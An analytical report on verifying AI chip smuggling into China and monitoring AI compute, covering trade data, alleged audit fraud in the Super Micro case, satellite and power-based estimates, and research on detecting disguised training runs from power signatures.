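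Smugglers could easily produce such a gap, because they had reason to deceive Malaysian officials, who might stop the shipment, but much less reason to deceive Chinese ones. Malaysian customs has since caught two misdeclared shipments. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes servers declared as "computer components", and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes others declared as electric components. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia, but the reports do not name the destinations.

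But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and each can be tested.

| Innocent explanation | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Servers made in Malaysia travel through Hong Kong or Singapore. China records where they were made, Malaysia where they went first. | Look for matching Malaysian exports to those ports, and for shipments onward to China. |
| Malaysia's export figures leave out goods that only pass through its ports or free zones. | Compare the gap with port and free-zone manifests. |
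| The two customs services file the same machine under different codes. | Add the codes for computer parts and other computers on both sides. |
| China's import values include freight and insurance, and Malaysia's export values do not. | Compare weights or numbers of machines instead of dollars. |
| Goods leave in one year and arrive in the next. | Shift one set of records by a month or two. |
| The servers contain ordinary processors, or AI chips that were lawful at the time. | Check the value per machine, then the chip models on dated invoices. |

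Freight and timing cannot explain much of the gap when one figure is six times the other. The World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* lists the country's exports without freight and its imports with freight, but shipping adds little to the price of servers because they are worth so much for their weight.

Shipment through a third port is a better explanation, because Malaysia does make servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. Even then, the shipments would be lawful only if the servers held no restricted chips, since sending those to China through Hong Kong is no more lawful than sending them directly.

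The test for different codes could mislead. If adding computer parts closed the gap, two customs services might have classified the same goods differently in good faith, or smugglers might have declared servers as parts, as in the June seizure. The value per item would help to tell these apart, because an eight-chip H100 server costs about $270,000, an unusually high price for a box of components. The codes are also very broad. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that Taiwan's public data put cheap laptops and Nvidia's most expensive servers under one heading.

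A good further check would be to repeat the comparison for goods nobody needs to smuggle, such as printers, and for servers in the years before the controls. If the gap appears only for servers and only after October 2023, most innocent explanations become much less likely.

High imports into Malaysia are weaker evidence of smuggling. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that the country imported $6.45 billion of AI and graphics chips in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. Such a rise would be likely even without smuggling, because Microsoft, Alibaba and others were opening data centres there.

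The trade gap may also become less useful. Chinese customs officers have been checking for smuggled Nvidia chips since late 2025, so importers now have a reason to lie on customs forms too. If exporters and importers both declare a server as parts, the smuggling will no longer show up as a gap between their records.

### Huawei's output

To conclude that a Chinese company must have smuggled chips, an analyst has to know how many Chinese-made chips it could have bought. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, does not publish its chip sales, and estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips, the investment research firm Bernstein 700,000, Epoch AI 800,000, and the chip analysts SemiAnalysis about 805,000.

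Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI says Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the 910C, used processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it from stockpiles. A low figure also suited Washington because it made the export controls look effective.

Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. It attributes about 80,000 of the Ascends to memory smuggled into China, and others to a mixture of smuggled and stockpiled memory. Even a data centre that uses only Huawei chips may therefore involve a breach of American export controls.

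Chip sales are easier to count for smaller Chinese makers that are publicly traded. Cambricon disclosed in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimated from divisional revenue that about 7,200 of these were cheap chips for small devices and subtracted them, leaving about 110,000 AI chips.

Subtracting China's other sources of compute from its total is an unreliable way to estimate smuggling, because the amounts from those sources are too uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 460,000 H100-equivalents of lawful foreign chips, 904,000 of domestic chips and 1.03 million that it rents abroad. Its range for domestic chips alone runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million, a span of 540,000, which is larger than its estimate of 452,000 for smuggled chips. The amount of rented compute is even more uncertain.

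ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on how much compute China would need to train and run its models, which also came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This gives the total some support, but the ranges are so wide that the close match was partly luck, and the estimate doesn't show how much was smuggled.

Elimination is even less reliable for a single cluster. The 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells that DeepSeek might have needed for V4-Pro have about the same peak speed as 6,500 to 8,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. That is about 1% of Huawei's 2025 output by Epoch AI's estimate, and at most 4% by the Commerce Department's, so neither estimate can rule out that DeepSeek used Huawei chips. The reported failure to train V4 on Huawei chips and the traces in its weights are much better evidence of which chips DeepSeek used.

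### Control, fakery and proof of innocence

These estimates combine evidence from many parties. Nvidia's revenue figures are hard to fake because auditors check them and investors can sue. Customs declarations are easier to falsify, and resale listings are easier still. American prosecutors decide which smuggling cases to bring, and the estimators choose what detection rate to assume. Using all these sources makes it hard for any one party to control the result, but the smuggling estimate depends most on the sources that are easiest to distort.

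The estimates are good evidence that large-scale smuggling happens. Even if all the Megaspeed chips were where they should be, the other cases, the brokers and the trade gap would be difficult to explain without large-scale smuggling. But the estimates are almost useless as evidence against a specific company, because the national total would look much the same whether or not that company had bought smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts all mainland Chinese buyers into a single category and leaves out smuggled chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on China's computing systems as a lower bound.

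Even if China were innocent, it could not easily use these estimates to clear itself either. Disproving one case would lower the estimate, but nobody can disprove cases that an analyst assumes went undetected. Publishing a national total would help only if outsiders could check it. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech giving the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic and 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit. A company accused of smuggling could defend itself more easily, by producing invoices and serial numbers for its own chips.

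### Counting American compute

The same methods work better on the United States, where the largest owners and most of the chip designers publish accounts. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon has disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it deployed. Google does not disclose how many of its own chips, called TPUs, it buys, but Epoch AI infers the number from the earnings of Broadcom, which supplies them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

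A Chinese analyst could therefore estimate the American total with a much smaller percentage error than an American could estimate China's, but the American total is also much larger. If the United States has 72% of about 20 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 14 million, an error of 8% to 15% is 1.1 to 2.2 million. The upper figure is more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total. A treaty that set the same cap for both countries would be hard to check from sales data for either country.

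These figures would not reveal a secret American cluster. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be less than 1% of the American total, and Nvidia's revenue would probably already include the sale of its chips.

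## Counting chips on site, and how counts have been faked

Sales and customs records can suggest that many chips have gone missing, but they can't show whether a particular company still has the chips it bought. Checking that requires a site visit. The US Commerce Department makes such visits abroad, under the name post-shipment verification, and some server makers send their own auditors. A visit can clear an honest company, but a count can also be faked, as US prosecutors say happened in a Southeast Asian warehouse in August 2025.

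### How a physical inventory works

Inspectors start with a list of serial numbers for the chips that should be at the site. The list should come from the chipmaker's sales records, because a company that has secretly resold some chips could leave them off its own list. The inspectors draw a random sample from the list, and the company has to produce each chip in the sample. The company must not learn the sample in advance, or it could keep those chips and sell the rest.

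Inspectors seldom need to check everything. If a share *q* of the listed chips is missing and they make *n* random checks, then:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fraction *q* of the chips is missing, each random check has a probability of 1 − *q* of finding its chip present, and the probability that all *n* checks do is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 5% missing, 59 checks have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing chip. This number of checks is enough whether the site has 2,000 chips or 200,000.

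Small losses are much harder to find. If 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors need 299 checks for the same 95% chance of detection. They would need about 4,100 checks to detect the loss of one 72-chip rack from a site with 100,000 chips. Sampling therefore works well for catching a company that has resold much of its stock, but not one that is missing a single rack.

Seals and cameras help keep the count valid after the inspectors leave. A seal is a tag that breaks visibly if someone opens or moves the server, and cameras record what leaves the building. Without them, a company with several sites could truck the same servers from one to the next ahead of the inspectors. Repeat visits can detect chips removed after the first count. Three surprise visits with 20 new random checks each are about as likely to find missing chips as one visit with 60, as long as the missing chips stay missing.

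These checks test whether the listed chips are present. To test an accusation that a site has extra chips, such as smuggled ones in Shanghai or undeclared ones under a treaty, inspectors have to pick machines at random in the hall and look for their serial numbers on the list.

The formula also assumes that the inspector always notices when a chip is not really there. If inspectors noticed only one time in ten, 59 checks would have a 26% chance of success instead of 95%. Ten times as many checks would make up for this if the mistakes were random, but they usually aren't, because a fake that fools an inspector once will probably fool the same inspector again.

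### The Super Micro case

About half of the alleged diversion behind Epoch AI's smuggling estimate involves servers from the American maker Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

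At least $510 million worth of Nvidia chips and servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. New US export rules were due to take effect on 13 May, and *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a message in which Liaw urged a Company-1 executive to "run fast" before that date.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

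A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Sun allegedly said that preparing for it would take about 100 people, forklift operators, arranged meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Afterwards Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses, and Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" Prosecutors say the auditors had inspected dummies, non-working copies of servers that were already in China. They also say a Super Micro compliance worker was away during the audit, being entertained at Company-1's expense.

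In December the Commerce Department sent its own inspector. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that a recording from 18 December, the day before the inspection, allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly met the inspector under the name "Michael" and claimed to work for the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the inspector was deceived.

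If the allegations are true, the August audit failed because its checks could not tell a dummy from a server, so counting more units would not have helped. The Justice Department says that the defendants staged thousands of dummies, while Gerut writes of hundreds. Even if only 300 of the 2,107 units were fake, 20 random checks that could identify a dummy would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditors recorded far more than 20 units.

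Sun has since pleaded guilty, on 8 October 2026 according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the written agreement to 12 November. The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Obstruction was not among the charges in March. The reports of the plea list the counts but not Sun's own account of events, so the staged audit and the swapped stickers are still allegations, although video supports the second.

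The case against the other two men has not been tested in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. Its independent directors ran an inquiry and found no evidence that management knew of the alleged smuggling, a result the company had an interest in. The inquiry covered the transactions in the indictment but, as Fortune (2026) reported, only a selection of the other customers who had bought restricted products.

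### Labels and powered-on tests

A serial-number sticker is poor evidence that a particular chip is present, because anyone can move it to another box. Faking a label count with a hundred workers and a bus also costs almost nothing compared with what a smuggler stands to gain. If the 2,107 units had been genuine eight-chip servers, they would have been worth about $520 million at the case's average of $31,000 per chip.

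False labels can also hide real chips. In a separate case in Houston, prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. Covering Katy reports that an undercover agent watched workers swap labels in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and that agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

A better check is to switch the machine on. The inspector starts the server from a drive they brought, reads the serial number stored in each chip's electronics, and gives the chip a calculation that a slower one could not finish in the time allowed. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* points out that the machine that received a borrowed sticker had never been plugged in or booted. One attempt to start such a machine would have exposed the fraud.

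Smugglers could hide a cheap computer in each dummy and have it report the right serial number. The timed calculation is meant to catch that, and the trick is harder still if the real chips can sign their identity with a secret key. To get every dummy past both tests, the smugglers would need a real chip of the right type in each one, so they would gain nothing by removing the originals. They could still keep a few dozen real servers near the door for inspectors to test, so the inspectors have to choose which machines to start.

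Servers in boxes are hard to test, since a warehouse may not have enough power to run them. But AI chips lose value quickly, so a buyer with thousands of them still in boxes months after delivery should have to explain why. Inspectors could reasonably refuse to count any server until they see it running in a data centre.

The choice of test matters most to an honest company. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a buyer has diverted its chips, and that honest buyers always pass. If nine out of ten smugglers could pass a label count, a pass lowers the observer's suspicion only to 18%. If one in twenty could pass a test that requires the chips to be powered on, a pass lowers it to about 1%. Similarly, Nvidia's statement that it has located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips is much stronger evidence if its staff switched the machines on than if they only read the labels.

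### What a prosecution adds to an accusation

The anonymous official who accused DeepSeek in February risked very little by speaking. A criminal case usually begins with someone who risks more, because knowingly lying under oath is a crime. In the Houston case, a named agent of the Bureau of Industry and Security swore that the facts alleged against Benlin Yuan, one of the defendants, were true to the best of the agent's knowledge (Fox, *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, 2025). Still, an affidavit gives only the accuser's side, and the Justice Department notes that a criminal complaint is "not evidence". The allegations are properly tested when the defence can see the evidence and challenge it.

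Some of that evidence is much better than a press statement because the defendants wrote it themselves. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an exchange, now in the court records, between Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng. Prosecutors charged both men and a third in March 2026. Kelly had drafted a pitch to potential partners, and Zheng told him to remove every mention of China. When Kelly replied that other people already knew, Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence against us."

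Even so, the messages are evidence of a plan, not of chips in China. One seller's compliance checks stopped the group's $170 million order for 750 servers, and a second order also failed. Estimates of China's chip stock based on court cases must exclude such orders.

The defence can also question the government's conduct. The Justice Department announced the Houston case, which involves $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, hours before President Trump approved H200 sales to China. Defence lawyers argued that White House records on that decision might help to prove their client innocent. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026), Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors in June 2026 to hand over unpublished presidential material, after indicating that he would otherwise dismiss the case. Prosecutors replied that the records were privileged,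 and maintain that the shipments were unlicensed at the time, whatever Trump decided later.

Hoyt withdrew the demand on 15 June in an order that also delayed the trial (Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records*, 2026), and the defence got no records. But for a short time an American court was demanding the accusing government's internal policy records, which no foreign ministry could have obtained. One defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty, while Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

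Judges sometimes exclude evidence because of how investigators got it. EconoTimes reports that five chip-smuggling prosecutions involve 14 defendants and that a decision in one of them excluded key evidence, but it does not name the case. The trade-secrets trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is a better-documented example. FBI agents questioned Ding for three hours in the back of an unmarked vehicle. The judge found that they had violated his Miranda rights, which require police to warn suspects in custody that they may stay silent, and barred his statements from the trial. The judge let prosecutors keep what they found on Ding's phone and computers because he had given up his passwords voluntarily (MLex's *Judge suppresses statements made to FBI during interrogation of ex-Google engineer*, 2025).

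A court can therefore exclude a true confession, and a failed prosecution does not prove that the chips never left. But a public acquittal would hurt the government that brought the case, because Beijing could quote it for years, so prosecutors have reason to drop weak cases that an anonymous official could have leaked without consequences. In the earlier formula, *m* should be lower for an indictment than for a leak, and lower still for a conviction after a contested trial.

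But *m* should not be zero, because the enforcement agencies also gain from these cases. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for export controls in fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the workforce. Guilty pleas also cut short the testing of evidence. Sun's plea agreement obliges him to testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for September 2027, four months after Liaw's court date. He has good reason to help the prosecutors, since they will describe his cooperation to the judge, and Liaw's lawyers can point this out to a jury.

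### What a conviction leaves open

The court cases concern specific shipments. In Tampa, prosecutors say that a sham property company helped send 400 Nvidia A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that investigators stopped two more shipments containing H100s and H200s. A court can establish facts like these fairly well without finding out who used the chips in China or which model they trained. The Houston case went somewhat further, since court documents identified the Chinese company that had sought many of the chips, according to The Wire China, but this does not show that the company trained models on them.

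Proof against a smuggler is also not proof against the Chinese state. A judge upheld Ding's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage, because the evidence did not show that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Officials are less careful in press releases. When agents arrested Greg Lui in October 2026 over more than $300 million of servers, an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold them to "the Chinese government" (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors can probably win a smuggling case without proving who the final buyer was, so even a conviction might leave that claim untested.

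Beijing does not see an American court as neutral, because the court applies an American law that China rejects, in a case that American officials chose to bring. China's embassy in Washington responded with Beijing's usual complaint about American export controls and did not dispute where the shipments went.

The judges in Houston and California ruled against the US government on some points, so these courts do not simply side with it. Another government could accept their finding that certain servers went to China and still think that Washington had no right to forbid it. It could also compare the US cases with those elsewhere, such as the one in Taiwan over B300 servers.

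### If China were the accuser

Counting chips on site would become useful to China under a treaty that limited AI compute, though it could not settle China's accusation about backdoors. Under such a treaty, the United States would have to accept on its own territory the chip counts it now asks for at warehouses in Southeast Asia.

American companies would first have to declare their data centres and the serial numbers of the chips inside them. Cloud companies treat this information as a business secret, and a military planner could use a full list to choose targets. Congress would probably need to pass a law requiring private owners to admit foreign inspectors, as it did in 1998 for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

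A powered-on test would be harder to accept than a count. It takes a server away from a paying customer, and a large training run may have to pause if it loses a machine. Operators could offer machines already down for maintenance, but then the sample would no longer be random. The test also means running an inspector's software on a machine that may hold valuable model weights, and neither American nor Chinese companies would want to connect a drive from the other country. The two sides could examine the software together beforehand and erase each server before and after the test, but this would slow every check.

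A secret cluster is the hardest case, because inspectors who visit only declared sites will never see it. They might still detect it if they could pick serial numbers at random from the chipmakers' complete sales records and ask the United States to show them each chip. If the United States had 14 million H100s and was hiding 100,000 of them (0.7%), about 420 reliable checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one hidden chip.

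That depends on complete records, which American companies would supply. A secret government order could be missing from the list, and Google's own chips never appear in Nvidia's accounts. Broken chips would also cause false alarms. If owners had scrapped 1% of all chips without keeping proof, a sample of 420 would include, on average, about four that no one could produce, and Chinese officials would have little incentive to believe that they had been scrapped.

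## What power draw and satellite images can show

A cluster missing from every sales record still draws electricity and gives off heat. A large data centre needs heavy cables to bring in power and, because chips turn nearly all of that power into heat, rows of fans or cooling towers to remove it. Anyone with a good satellite image can look for this equipment, and a meter on the incoming cable can measure the load without access to the servers.

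### From the substation to the chip

High-voltage lines bring power to a substation, which lowers the voltage. The power then goes to the cooling system and to the servers, which hold ordinary processors, memory and network cards as well as AI chips. Most sites also keep diesel generators in case the grid fails.

Satellite images show only the equipment that is outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation to distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Most of these features can be identified in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

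Telling an AI data centre from an ordinary one is harder, and visible-light images are unlikely to show the difference, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Densely packed cooling equipment is a clue, because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. Infrared images can help show whether a building is in use, since a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

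A power company knows a site's load much more precisely than any satellite analyst, but a foreign government can't just ask for that data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests getting grid data through espionage or placing devices that measure activity on the grid. In the United States, outsiders can link sites to the surrounding grid, but far too coarsely to measure one building's load. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), for example, matched AI data centres to local utilities' territories and to generators within 20 miles. China's grid companies are state-owned, so a foreign accuser would have to steal their data or trust what they provide.

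### Converting power into chips

Once an analyst has a figure for a site's power, the number of chips follows by division:

number of chips = site power ÷ (server power per chip × facility overhead)

Server power per chip is the draw of a whole server divided by the number of AI chips in it. Facility overhead covers the facility's remaining power use. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.14 for other computing equipment and a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Multiplying 1.14 by 1.3, the midpoint of that range, gives a combined overhead of about 1.48.

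Nvidia's data sheets give a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 server and about 14.3 kilowatts for an eight-chip B200 server. The best available figure for Huawei comes from a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, and *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 113,000 working Ascend chips. Together, these figures give an estimated 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or 1.32 after removing the factor of 1.14.

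For a site that draws 100 megawatts, the results are:

| Assumed chip | Server power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | 1.28 kW | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 1.79 kW | 38,000 | 94,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.32 kW | 51,000 | 39,000 |

The H100 and Ascend counts differ by only about 4%, so even a perfect power reading could not distinguish smuggled H100s from Huawei Ascends. But the same 100 megawatts would support 2.4 times as much computing with Blackwells as with Ascends. An accuser who assumes Blackwells and a government that admits only to Ascends could agree on the building's power while the accuser reports 94,000 H100-equivalents and the government 39,000.

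The power figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. If the 100-megawatt figure were off by up to that much, the true figure could be from 71 to 140 megawatts, and the site could have between 28,000 and 132,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chip.

Analysts also have to distinguish capacity from consumption. Epoch AI says data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If a meter shows an average of 100 megawatts, the site's capacity is probably 125 to 167 megawatts, and the number of chips is 25% to 67% higher than in the table. Counting cooling fans can instead lead analysts to overestimate the number of chips, because the fans may serve racks that are still empty.

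### Satellite surveys in the United States and China

Epoch AI runs the largest public survey of AI data centres. It covers 96 sites, mostly American, whose computing equipment has a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this was 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It acknowledges that the survey misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount.

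The survey estimates power mainly from cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same capacity. Elsewhere, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of reference values. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those values, so the errors could be larger at new sites.

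Misidentifying cooling equipment can make a power estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's model first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size, because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed and corrected the error, but a government that wanted to find a huge hidden cluster might have published the original estimate.

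Analysts can cross-check American sites against permits, which many local authorities put online. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts and based on sources such as company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. Cottier and Bye had some company documents and local announcements for Horinger but relied mainly on images.

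The Horinger campus has three zones with nearly identical buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern one because it had far fewer cooling towers. They estimated that the four finished buildings in the other zones could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three appeared to be running. Signs included water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around the fans. The ghosts appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between.

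Epoch AI then assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, which is the reported rate for the area. This gives the 170 megawatts for the three running buildings. Cottier and Bye convert this into 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, even though the analysts had high-resolution images and spent months studying the site.

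They inferred the make of the chips from Huawei's sales, which is reasonable for a campus that Huawei owns. If the three buildings were full of Nvidia Blackwells instead, they would hold about 83,000 chips, or 209,000 H100-equivalents, and could look the same from above. It is less clear who owns the chips at a second Inner Mongolian site, run by the Chinese data-centre company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100-equivalents there, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

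Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's compute. That is roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 450,000 Blackwells. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) gives a count of 770,000 chips, a difference of hundreds of thousands for a site that nobody is trying to hide. The paper also gives a computing load of nearly 1 gigawatt, which would leave only 1.3 kilowatts for each chip. A Blackwell server needs about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so either the count is wrong or the paper counts chips differently.

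### The alleged DeepSeek cluster in Inner Mongolia

In February the American official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwells said the chips were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Unemployment Labs later estimated that the cluster for V4-Pro had 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, which would draw 5 to 7 megawatts, including cooling. The 6,000 chips at the top of the outer range would need about 16 megawatts. The first building to open at Horinger has 42 megawatts of computing equipment, so DeepSeek's cluster could have fitted into about a tenth of it.

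The region also has so many data centres that a match would be weak evidence. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) describes cranes across the skyline of Ulanqab, a city that some of China's biggest technology companies are moving into. It reports that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops by August 2026. A photograph of a large AI data centre there would be almost equally likely whether the official was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

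Coordinates would make the claim much easier to test. If images from February showed bare ground at the named site, the official would have been wrong about the location. If they showed a finished building with dense cooling equipment and running fans, the claim that DeepSeek had a working cluster there would be more credible, though someone would still have to show that DeepSeek was using it.

TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek is building a data centre in the region and plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there, to run models for users and not to train them. Based on Epoch AI's figures for a planned building at Horinger, those chips would need about 280 megawatts of power for computing equipment. If DeepSeek put 2,500 Blackwells in the same buildings, they would add less than 2% to that demand, well within the error of any satellite estimate.

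Power draw and satellite images could support or undermine the claim that a cluster of a certain size exists at a certain place. They can't show whether its chips are Blackwells, or whether DeepSeek smuggled them, bought them lawfully or rented them from someone else.

### Telling training from serving users

A power meter inside the site can show more, because training and inference use power in different patterns. In each training step, the chip runs the model forward on some data, works backward to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Inference only runs the model forward.

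For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks, and trained a classifier on them. It separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because it produces a short, deep dip in power.

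They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. An improved classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had not been trained on examples of the disguise being tested. The hardest disguise updated only a small set of add-on weights, in short bursts between long stretches of inference. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule to detect the dip. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

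Chips also have built-in power and temperature sensors, which are cheaper to use than a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested them on nine Nvidia chip models and recognised training with 98.2% accuracy and about 3% false alarms. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises. The larger problem is that the operator's software reads these sensors, so a cheating state could replay old readings unless the hardware prevented it.

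An inspector can record a GPU's supply current during permitted work and raise an alarm when the current departs from that record, without learning what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds. A separate test also caught training that ran alongside inference on the same chip.

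The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring a site with 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to monitor a small sample or require much longer patterns before acting.

An operator could also cheat while the inspectors were making their reference recording. In Kimpson's test, adding 90 seconds of training (18 five-second windows) to the recordings that set the alarm threshold was enough to stop the monitor from detecting one kind of mixed workload. The added training caused no extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors.

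### Metering a whole site

A treaty would more likely put one meter on a site's incoming power cable than a probe on every server, which would be expensive and intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, then pause to exchange results, often about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In tests on simulated sites, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers had no measurements from a real site. Their model of training is based on published power data, but they built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real traces.

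The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. A utility meter that records one average every 15 minutes would therefore be useless for detection, although it would be fine for estimating the number of chips.

In the simulation, mixing training with other work did not hide it, even when training used only 20% of the power. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still detected 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. In a small experiment, a model trained with this disguise needed 93% more training data to reach the same quality.

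Real sites will cause more false alarms than simulated ones because some ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm. If 5% of innocent sites did such work, the false-alarm rate would be about 6% instead of 1%, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm would fall from 96 to 16. A site may also have permission for small training runs, and the rhythm alone does not show which run it comes from or how large that run is.

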